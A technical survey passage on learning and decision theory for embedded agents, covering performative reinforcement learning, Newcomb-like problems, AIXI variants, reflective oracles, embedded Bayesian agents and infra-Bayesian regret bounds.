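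*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the missing terms to the standard gradient, one for the change in rewards and one for the change in transitions. This requires a differentiable model of how the environment responds. In the paper's experiments, the method earned clearly more reward than two algorithms designed to find stable policies. Its guarantee is much weaker, because it only places the policy's value within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that margin is 10, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy is already within it.

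### Stability without a weak response

The weak-response assumption would fail for opponents who change their behaviour abruptly. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, removes the need for this assumption by allowing mixtures of policies. The agent draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. A mixture's *stability gap* is the most the agent could have gained by using a single policy in every episode, if each episode's environment had stayed the same.

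The algorithm, *Hedge*, multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its current value, so better actions gradually become more likely. In a one-state problem with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\ln 2/(2T)}$, even if the environment's response is discontinuous. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.006.

In Death in Damascus, where rewards go up to 10, this guarantee means the agent averages at least 4.94 out of a possible 5. In Newcomb's problem, where rewards go up to 15, it means the agent takes only one box under 2 per cent of the time on average. Hedge reliably finds stable behaviour, which helps the agent in Death in Damascus but hurts it in Newcomb's problem.

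With several states, the result depends on how the possible gain in each state is weighted. *Local* stability weights it by how often the current policy visits the state, and a version of Hedge achieves this however the environment responds. *Global* stability, the full requirement, weights it by how often the alternative policy would visit the state, and Mandal proves that sometimes no mixture comes close to achieving it.

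The counterexample is a chain of stages that the agent must survive to earn anything. Each stage offers the same two actions, and one of them is safe at every stage. The environment makes safe whichever action leaves the deployed policy worse off. Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action is fatal 20 per cent of the time. A policy that mixes the actions evenly survives the whole chain 35 per cent of the time. If the environment makes each action safe in half the episodes, always taking the first action would succeed 100 per cent of the time in one half and 11 per cent in the other, an average of 55 per cent. Sticking to one action is better because survival probabilities multiply across stages. Near the even mixture, changing the policy at a single stage gains almost nothing, so the local test does not detect this improvement.

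If the transition probabilities stay close to some common set under every policy, another version of Hedge approaches global stability to within a gap of $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $\varepsilon_P$ measures the largest shift. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, the gap is 9, while the most any policy can earn is 10. Mandal calls the gap unavoidable, but for 20 actions the accompanying lower bound is only about 0.011 and applies only to learners that observe at most about 8,300 trajectories.

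### Situations the agent never meets

An environment could also run a copy of the agent. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes *extended environments*, where rewards can depend on what the agent would do after any history, including one that could never occur. Two agents may therefore earn different rewards even if they behave identically in every situation they can reach. The environment can also train the copy on different experiences from the agent's own, so it can respond to the agent's learning rule as well as its current policy.

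In the *Tempting Button* environment, a button appears a quarter of the time, and the agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for ignoring it. When there is no button, the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed one and gains 1 if it wouldn't have. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn and never pushing averages +0.5. As in Newcomb's problem, pushing gives the higher immediate reward but is the worse policy. After 100,000 steps, Q-learning averaged −0.45, and three deep-learning algorithms, including the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO, averaged between −0.50 and −0.24.

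Alexander and colleagues propose measuring self-reflection by an agent's performance across many such environments. Their first library of 25 environments is not yet a convincing test, because the highest score, 0.76, was achieved by a trivial rule that takes the first action it has never seen punished. They attribute this result to the library's lack of sophistication.

### Games and larger decision processes

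One might object that a new kind of decision process is unnecessary here, because game theory already covers agents that respond to each other. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The car company could be the leader, with other drivers as followers.

Bell and colleagues agree that some of their examples fit this description. But players in a game choose the response that is best for them, whereas an NDP can respond in any way. For example, most people probably don't reason correctly about rare events like car crashes, and they use simplified models of how self-driving cars behave.

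Treating the problem as a game would not solve it either. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium if both players use it. *Fictitious play*, a game-theoretic relative of value-based learning, can converge only to Nash equilibria, and sometimes it doesn't converge. Mandal and colleagues also cite a proof that finding the leader's best strategy in stochastic games is NP-hard.

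Another objection is that an ordinary MDP can represent Newcomb's problem, and it can if the predictor guesses the action itself with fixed accuracy. At 90 per cent accuracy, taking one box yields 9 on average and taking both yields 6, so Q-learning will learn to take one. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learners reach the maximum-expected-utility solution in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues accept that such versions are ordinary MDPs, but they consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities.

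A modeller can also turn their version into an ordinary problem by treating the choice of a whole policy as a single action. The action "take one box with probability $p$" then has a fixed expected reward of $5+5p$, and a learner that compares such actions will find that $p = 1$ is best. Earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems mostly used this approach. However, the learner can no longer use experience with one policy to learn about another. With ten states and two actions, a Q-table has 20 entries, but there are 1,024 deterministic policies to try and infinitely many that randomise.

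Bell and colleagues mention neural networks that predict a policy's value from a description of the policy. These networks could share experience between similar policies, but nobody had yet shown them to be practical for this purpose. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) instead approaches Newcomb-like problems with one state using agents that plan for the worst case over a set of hypotheses.

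## Bayesian agents that must predict their own actions

The Q-learners that take both of Newcomb's boxes have no way to represent the predictor. A Bayesian learner can represent it, because its hypotheses can describe other agents, how those agents learn and what they predict about the learner. This works even if nothing in the world stays fixed, but it requires realizability, which is hard to arrange when the world contains agents as complicated as the learner, or when the learner has to predict itself.

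### A fixed budget for bad predictions

A forecaster's *log loss* is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 50 per cent chance loses one bit, and one who gave it 25 per cent loses two. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the loss for the sequence is the sum of the losses at each step.

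A Bayesian predictor $\rho$ averages its hypotheses $\lambda$ by their prior weights $w(\lambda)$, so $\rho(x) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(x)$. If the truth $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses, it contributes one term to this sum, and none of the other terms is negative. Therefore $\rho(x) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$ for every sequence $x$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\rho(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x)} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

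The left-hand side is the predictor's excess loss compared with a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. A prior weight of $2^{-10}$ limits the total expected excess to ten bits. Since the expected excess at each step is never negative, it can be a tenth of a bit or more on at most 100 steps. The bound does not restrict when those steps occur.

The proof needs only that $\rho(x) \ge c\,\mu(x)$ for some constant $c > 0$, in which case $\rho$ *dominates* $\mu$. Dominance also gives a stronger result: with probability 1, the predictor's probabilities for the entire future converge to the true ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, uses this result throughout. Unlike Watkins and Dayan's theorem, it doesn't require fixed transition probabilities or repeated visits to any state. But it covers only predictions about what actually happens,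 so a learner can be wrong forever about the results of actions it never takes.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses assign *lower semicomputable* probabilities, meaning that a program can produce lower bounds that converge to them. AIXI's weighted average of all its hypotheses is also lower semicomputable, so the average is itself one of the hypotheses.

AIXI's policy is harder to compute than the environments in its hypotheses. To act, AIXI must find the action with the highest value, but lower bounds on those values may never show which action that is. An action with a lower bound of 0.5 might still turn out to be better than one with a lower bound of 0.6. AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains a second AIXI and any sequence of events that includes its own actions, so the log-loss bound no longer applies in either case.

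Adding the missing policy to the hypotheses does not solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues describe two players who each keep a list of policies that the other might follow and play the best response to their beliefs. If the first player's policy is missing from the second player's list, adding it changes the second player's beliefs. The second player's best response may then change to a policy that may be missing from the first player's list. Each list would have to contain the other player's best response, which itself depends on the other player's list. Game theorists call the search for such a class of hypotheses the *grain of truth problem*.

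### Joint AIXI

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses *joint AIXI*, the most direct way to embed AIXI. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only its *percepts* (observations and rewards). Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, as if a single program had produced it.

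To plan, joint AIXI needs to know what would follow from each action. It gets this by conditioning. If $h$ is the history so far and $\xi$ is the average of the hypotheses $\nu_i$ with prior weights $w_i$, then

$$\xi(e \mid h a) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}.$$

Joint AIXI follows the policy that would earn the most reward if percepts had these probabilities. The important difference from AIXI is that a hypothesis gains weight by predicting not only percepts well but also actions, including the action under consideration.

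Suppose a cleaning robot has two equally likely hypotheses. The first predicts that the robot will sweep with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.1. When the robot evaluates sweeping, it conditions on that action, which raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. If the floor is clean under the first hypothesis and dirty under the second, sweeping looks worthwhile even if it has no effect on the floor.

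Wyeth and Hutter test this agent's predictions in a very simple environment where each action is 0 or 1, the reward equals the action, and there are no observations. AIXI's prior includes this environment, so AIXI's excess loss stays below a fixed bound for any sequence of actions.

The joint predictor has no such limit. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint predictor gives to the correct echo does not converge to 1. It falls below some fixed level under 1 infinitely often. If that level were 0.9, each such step would add at least 0.15 bits of loss, so the total would eventually exceed any finite limit.

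The two predictors differ because a joint hypothesis must describe where the actions come from as well as the echo. If the actions come from a computable rule or from fair coin flips, then that source combined with the echo is one of the hypotheses, and the bound applies. The sequence in the theorem has to be one for which no such combination gives the bound, so no program can produce it.

It helps to *normalise* the predictor, which means rescaling its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less because some programs halt or run forever without producing anything more. If the predictor gives 0.6 to one percept and 0.1 to the other, normalisation divides both by 0.7, which gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after normalisation, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic, lower semicomputable environment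 that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

Together, the two theorems show what goes wrong in the echo environment. Normalisation repairs the prediction on the bad sequence, so the probability of the wrong echo must become negligible compared with that of the right one. The predictor therefore learns the echo, but it keeps leaving some probability for the sequence to end, which accounts for almost all of the shortfall in the right echo's probability.

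The positive theorem gives no rate of convergence and covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, though the question is open. They also mention another mixture that weights each joint hypothesis only by how well it has predicted percepts. This mixture dominates AIXI's, so it keeps the log-loss bound in the echo environment.

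It remains unknown whether joint AIXI learns to behave well under its own policy. The negative theorem lets an adversary choose the actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own and may never produce a sequence that keeps its predictions from converging. If it settled on action 1 forever, its actions would be computable and its predictions would converge. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as adversarial because joint AIXI's policy, like AIXI's, is not among its hypotheses, and they could not find a useful guarantee about it.

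### Three ways to count one's own action

Joint AIXI treats an action as evidence about the world, but a Bayesian agent does not have to. In 2015 Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Hutter extended causal and evidential decision theory to agents that act repeatedly, and the evidential theory split in two. The resulting three rules can use the same beliefs. They differ in what the agent conditions on when it predicts the next percept:

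- **Sequential causal decision theory** treats the action as an intervention from outside, written $\rho(e \mid h, do(a))$. The agent updates its beliefs on percepts but not on its own actions.
- **Sequential action-evidential decision theory** conditions on the current action, $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, as joint AIXI does.
- **Sequential policy-evidential decision theory** conditions on the policy that the agent intends to follow from now on, $\rho(e \mid h, \pi)$.

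Parfit's Hitchhiker distinguishes all three. In Miles's one-step version, a causal reasoner notes that her choice can't affect the driver's judgement, so she refuses to pay. An action-evidential reasoner takes her choice as evidence of what the driver has predicted, so she pays.

In the original story, the hitchhiker gets the ride before she decides whether to pay. In the desert she can only ask for help, which every hitchhiker does, so asking is no evidence about whether she will pay. By the time she reaches the city, the ride is part of her history, and paying can't make it more likely. Action-evidential and causal reasoners therefore both keep their money. A policy-evidential reasoner compares whole plans while still in the desert, and the plan that includes paying is worth far more. But if she plans again in the city instead of carrying out that plan, the rest of her policy is no longer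 evidence about the ride, and she won't pay either.

| Rule | Pays in the one-step version? | Pays if the ride comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | No |
| Action-evidential | Yes | No |
| Policy-evidential | Yes | Yes, if she keeps to the plan she made in the desert |

Wyeth and Hutter similarly call joint AIXI's rule arguably short-sighted, because the agent's predictions do not take into account the decisions it intends to make later.

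Meulemans and colleagues adopt the action-evidential rule for their own agents because it makes new forms of cooperation possible. It is also more practical, since current AI models that predict sequences estimate conditional probabilities, and it is hard to get causal interventions from them. They leave out the policy-evidential rule because they find it hard to formalise in their setting.

### Reflective oracles

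An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could settle. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether a given program will ever stop, but it can't do this for programs that consult the oracle themselves. Those programs require a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation for programs that consult it. Giving AIXI a halting oracle would enlarge its class of hypotheses, but AIXI would still be harder to compute than any hypothesis in the new class.

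A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a threshold $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The exception for ties prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is a tie, so random answers are allowed. A fair coin was also the only stable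 policy in Death in Damascus.

With such an oracle, an agent can choose the better of two actions without being more powerful than its hypotheses. If the actions have values $V_0$ and $V_1$ between 0 and 1, the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(V_1 - V_0)$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half, which is true exactly when $V_1 > V_0$. Since the hypotheses can use the oracle too, they include a world that contains this agent, and the log-loss bound applies again.

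Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found one that is *limit computable*, which means that a program's successive guesses eventually converge to the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedding. It can run as an algorithm that gives its current best guess whenever someone stops it. Nobody has shown the same for AIXI without allowing it small errors.

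Its main weakness, they say, is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program. Faster code has no obvious value to an agent that never runs out of time. The theorems also assume that all the agents use the same oracle. And if a program might never produce an output, the oracle can divide the missing probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1, regardless of how simple the hypotheses are. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this does not harm the convergence result or the log-loss bound.

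Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extend the approach in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Earlier work on the grain of truth problem usually assumed that the players repeat a game whose rules they know. Here, $n$ players play one long game and know only that it belongs to some countable class. The paper makes essentially no assumptions about the structure of the games. At each step, all the players act at once, and then each receives an observation and a reward. For example, two shops might join a new trading site, each unsure how the site ranks offers or how the other shop sets its prices. Each shop's environment consists of the site and the other shop together, and its hypotheses must include that environment. According to Meulemans and colleagues, this paper and the 2016 work solve the problem for agents that keep their own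 policies separate from the environment.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching through everything it might do until the end of time. *Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces most of this search with a prediction of its own behaviour. It has a set of hypotheses about the environment, with average $\xi$, and another about its own policy, with average $\zeta$. At each step it takes the action

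$$\arg\max_a \; Q_{\xi^{\zeta}}(h, a),$$

which is the best action on the assumption that the agent will afterwards behave as $\zeta$ predicts.

An agent that looks only one step ahead, instead of searching over future actions as AIXI does, may still come to plan further ahead. As the agent keeps choosing the best next action, $\zeta$ learns to predict that it will go on doing so. The prediction then includes one step of planning, and the agent adds a second when it uses that prediction to choose its next action. If this continues, the agent's effective horizon grows without limit.

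Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under two main conditions. One is that the agent's actual policy is among its hypotheses about itself, which they assumed but did not prove for any particular class. Wyeth and Hutter report that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* supplies the missing proof using reflective oracles.

The second condition, *sensibly off-policy*, concerns the gap between the best value the agent could get and the value it would get by behaving as it predicts. The expected gap after an arbitrary action must not be much larger than the expected gap after the action the agent would normally take. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it may be at most about 11 per cent larger.

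An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can get stuck without such a condition. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 a day by waiting outside a door. If it opens the door, it earns nothing that day, but the next day it can pull a lever that gives a reward of 1 and returns it outside. The agent's self-model gives only a 5 per cent chance that it would pull the lever. Over two days, without discounting, waiting earns 0.2 and opening the door appears to earn 0.05, so the agent waits. Once inside, it would pull the lever, since that is the best next action. But it never goes inside, and its self-model is never wrong about anything that happens. Planning two steps ahead would solve this problem, but adding a second door would recreate it.

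Meulemans and colleagues prove that similar failures occur even with AIXI's preference for short programs. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal computer for which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though its policy is among its hypotheses. The theorem refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that every reasonable class of hypotheses meets the second condition.

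### Predicting a whole universe

Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its policy, which it learns about from its actions, and its environment, which it learns about from its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues combine these beliefs in their *embedded Bayesian agent*, which has hypotheses about *universes*, each describing the agent's policy and environment together. After each action, the agent updates these hypotheses on both the action and the resulting percept.

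Each universe is closed and leaves the agent nothing to choose, like the chain of an MDPEA, but the agent doesn't know which universe it lives in. When it considers an action, it rules out every deterministic universe in which it does something else. It then takes the action for which the remaining universes are best, as if its choice determined which universe was real.

For this to make sense, the agent's beliefs must give every possible history and action a probability above zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this a *grain of uncertainty*. Without it, the agent would face $0/0$, like the robot that is certain it will not sweep. The agent can meet this requirement by giving some probability to a single universe in which everything happens at random.

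The agent can plan to an unlimited depth, or it can plan $k$ steps ahead and rely on its self-model after that. Leaving out a constant that scales the values, the $k$-step version uses

$$Q^k(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho(e \mid ha)}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{k-1}(hae, a')\Big], \qquad Q^1(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho(e \mid ha)}\big[r + \gamma V_\rho(hae)\big],$$

where $V_\rho$ is the value the agent expects if both it and the world behave as $\rho$ predicts. The formula resembles the Bellman equation, but $h$ is the entire history instead of a state. The predictions can also include the agent's own future learning and that of others.

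Joint beliefs about policy and environment can reduce the loss an agent incurs while learning. Suppose the true policy and the true environment each have a prior weight of $2^{-10}$. An agent that keeps them separate gives the pair a weight of $2^{-20}$, so its excess loss could reach 20 bits. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, an embedded agent might give the whole universe a weight of $2^{-12}$, which would limit its excess loss to 12 bits. These are only upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues give cases in which both agents make identical predictions. They also prove that if the universe is drawn from the joint prior, the joint predictor's average loss is no higher than that of the agent that keeps them separate.

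### Playing against a possible copy

The effect on behaviour shows up in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Meulemans and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the players care only about their payoff in the current round, but they remember earlier rounds.

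Both players start with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, they assume the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let $c$ be the current probability of a copy, and $q$ the chance that an independent player cooperates. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{cooperate: } 2c + 2(1-c)q, \qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-c)q.$$

The terms with $q$ are equal, so cooperating is better whenever $c$ is above one half.

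With $\alpha = 0.1$, both players begin by defecting. They have the same prior and break ties the same way, so they always make the same move. Each round raises $c$, because a copy is certain to match while an independent player would match only by coincidence. Suppose the chance that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far falls to 53, 29, 17 and then 11 per cent over the first four rounds. Then $c$ is just over one half after the fourth round, and both players cooperate from the fifth round on. If that chance never fell below one in nine, they would defect forever.

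Cooperation here is not ratifiable in Bell and colleagues' sense, because defecting against a copy whose policy is to cooperate yields a reward of 3 instead of 2. The embedded agent cooperates because it takes its own defection as evidence that the copy is defecting too.

However, an agent doesn't need joint beliefs to behave this way. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent with one extra hypothesis, that its own move *causes* the other player to make the same move. The hypothesis is false, but if its prior probability is $\alpha$, the agent starts to cooperate under essentially the same condition. The embedded version gives a better reason for a high $\alpha$. A universe with two identical agents needs a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short programs makes copies fairly likely, though how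 likely depends on the choice of universal computer.

### What the agents converge to

Convergence theorems for these agents concern equilibria instead of optimal policies. In an *$\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about what will happen, and the probability those beliefs give any event is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would follow from other actions.

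An *embedded equilibrium* is stricter because the agents must also agree on how to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently. In more general environments, the agents see different but related parts of what happens. The equilibrium is then *correlated*, as if each agent had received a private message before play began.

All the results in the table require the agent's beliefs to contain a grain of uncertainty and to dominate the true universe, which includes the agent's own policy.

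| How far the agents plan | Setting | Further conditions | What play approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without limit | A repeated game with known rewards, where everyone sees every move | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium |
| Without limit | The same | All agents have the same beliefs about universes | An embedded equilibrium |
| Without limit | Any multi-agent environment | None | A subjective correlated embedded equilibrium |
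| A fixed $k$ steps | Any multi-agent environment | Two more dominance conditions; sensibly off-policy | The same, with nearly best responses |
| Further and further, with errors shrinking to zero | Any multi-agent environment | None | The same, with nearly best responses |

Requiring the agent's prior to dominate the true universe is unusual, because that universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the prior. If a designer changes the prior to include the true universe, the agent acts differently, so the true universe changes too. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles solve this problem for embedded agents as well.

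The *reflective universal inductor* is an alternative. Its oracle answers questions about the predictor's own probabilities, such as whether it assigns probability greater than $p$ to the next bit being 1. Programs that never produce an output add nothing to the predictions, so no probability has to be divided arbitrarily. However, all the agents must have the same prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. The query limit rules out planning infinitely far ahead, but it allows an agent to plan further and further ahead.

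Subjective embedded equilibria provide a much weaker guarantee than a convergence theorem for Q-learning does. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in a general environment, *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. A robot might stand in a corner forever because it believes every other action leads to disaster. Standing still is then its best response, and nothing it observes there contradicts the belief. The same is true of ordinary Bayesian agents in such environments, so embedding does not cause the problem.

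A Bayesian agent explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up, so an agent that believes strongly enough that exploring would lead to disaster never explores. Q-learning's convergence theorem rules this out by requiring endless exploration. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting more active exploration methods, such as Thompson sampling, to agents with joint beliefs, but they leave this to future work.

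## Worst-case hypotheses and their regret bounds

The equilibrium theorems for Bayesian agents allow a robot to stand in a corner forever, which a good regret bound would rule out. *Infra-Bayesianism* is meant to keep regret bounds while relaxing realizability. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) proposed it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) to solve the grain of truth problem. Each hypothesis describes only part of the environment, and the agent plans for the worst case in the rest.

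### Why regret bounds

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction by Brittany Gelb, traces the framework to Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda*. The aim of this research programme is a mathematical theory of agents, which should produce regret bounds, guarantees that a given algorithm loses at most a given amount of reward in every environment of a given class. Such a bound is more informative than AIXI's optimality under its own prior, because it covers each environment separately and shows how fast the agent learns.

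The agenda's interest in learning comes from AI alignment. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a world of many agents, including AIs that act on behalf of their users. The agents know only part of each other's goals and behaviour, so they have to learn the rest. The assumption of realizability is hard to defend in such a world.

The usual way to drop realizability is *agnostic* learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees doing almost as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak consider this hopeless for large classes, because the regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies. With a hundred states and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, which multiplies the regret by about $10^{15}$. Infra-Bayesianism keeps a class of hypotheses about the environment but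 requires much less of each one.

### Hypotheses with a worst case

An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give a set of distributions without assigning a probability to each one. This lack of probabilities is called *Knightian uncertainty*. The simplest such hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of distributions, where "convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The agent values a choice by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

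*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people will pay the same for a bet on red as for a bet on black, but they pay less for either bet on the second urn. No Bayesian prior explains these lower prices, because if the prize is \$100, the two bets on an urn must be worth \$100 together. If the agent allows any chance of red between 40 and 60 per cent, each bet on the second urn is worth only \$40 in the worst case.

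Randomising can now be better than any fixed choice. An agent that flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth \$50. A Bayesian agent never gains from randomising like this.

### Why ruled-out branches still count

Credal sets work well for a single decision, but updating them is harder. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1 immediately. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and wins 1 if it guesses the colour correctly.

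Before the draw, guessing black is the safer plan. It wins on every black or yellow ball, so it succeeds two times out of three whatever the mix, while the plan to guess red might succeed only one time in three. But if the agent updates each distribution by Bayes' rule after it hears "not yellow", guessing black has a worst-case value of 0, because there may be no black balls, while guessing red still has a value of at least 1/3. The agent therefore switches to red, which guarantees only half the reward that its original plan did.

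The mistake comes from forgetting the yellow balls. If there are no black balls, then 60 of the 90 balls are yellow, and the agent was likely to win without guessing. Infra-Bayesianism keeps track of that value with an *affine measure*, a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$ that consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ with a weight $\lambda$, and a fixed amount $b$. For a reward function $f$, a set $\Psi$ of affine measures gives the *lower expectation*

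$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f] = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi} \big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b\big).$$

Let $L$ equal 1 for histories that agree with the latest observation and 0 for all others, and let $g$ be the total reward of a history. The update changes each affine measure as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

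The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second part adds the expected reward from the histories the observation ruled out. The agent then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1.

If the urn has no black balls, the update leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and moves the other 2/3 into the fixed amount. If it has no yellow balls, the update changes nothing. These two extremes determine the worst cases. This example needs no rescaling.

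| Stage and guess | No black balls | No yellow balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Before the draw, black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| After Bayes' rule, red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After Bayes' rule, black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| After the infra-Bayesian update, red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After the infra-Bayesian update, black | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With the infra-Bayesian update, the agent guesses black as planned. A Bayesian agent can forget the ruled-out branches because it has only one measure, so the fixed amount adds the same value to every choice. The rescaling removes that amount, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

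The hitchhiker who pays once she is safe also keeps to a plan she made earlier. Kosoy and Appel's introduction suggests that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to *updateless* decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. An infra-Bayesian agent still has fixed channels for actions and observations. A later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, tries to do without them. Filan (2022) discusses it with its inventor in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

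### Regret against a guaranteed reward

Kosoy's regret bounds start with *bandits*, decision problems without states. In each round, the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and observes an outcome that determines its reward. In an *imprecise bandit*, a hypothesis $H$ assigns each arm $x$ a credal set $H(x)$ of outcome distributions. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Nature stands for whatever the modeller can't predict and need not be a real opponent.

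An agent that knew $H$ could choose the arm with the best worst case and guarantee itself a certain reward per round. Kosoy measures regret against that guarantee:

$$\text{Regret}(N) = N \max_x \min_{P \in H(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \min_{\text{nature}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(x_n,y_n)\Big].$$

This is a weaker benchmark than the best policy for the actual environment. If one arm guarantees 0.4 but another happens to yield 0.7, an agent that gets 0.4 has no regret.

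One of Kosoy's examples concerns traffic lights. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but their choice between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split to nature. The learner has to find the total but doesn't need to model why people choose one or the other.

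The main theorem covers hypotheses that satisfy these conditions:

- They restrict only the expected outcome, and the restrictions are linear equations.
- The equations depend linearly on the unknown parameters.
- The reward is convex in the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.

Under these conditions, Kosoy's algorithm has regret of at most

$$\tilde{O}\Big(R\,S^{-1} D_Z^{2}\, D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\, C\Big),$$

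where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations, $C$ is the range of the rewards and $R$ measures the scale of the hypotheses. $S$ is small if the equations only just graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes, where a tiny error in an equation can greatly change which outcomes it allows. The growth with $\sqrt{N}$ can't be improved in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require it.

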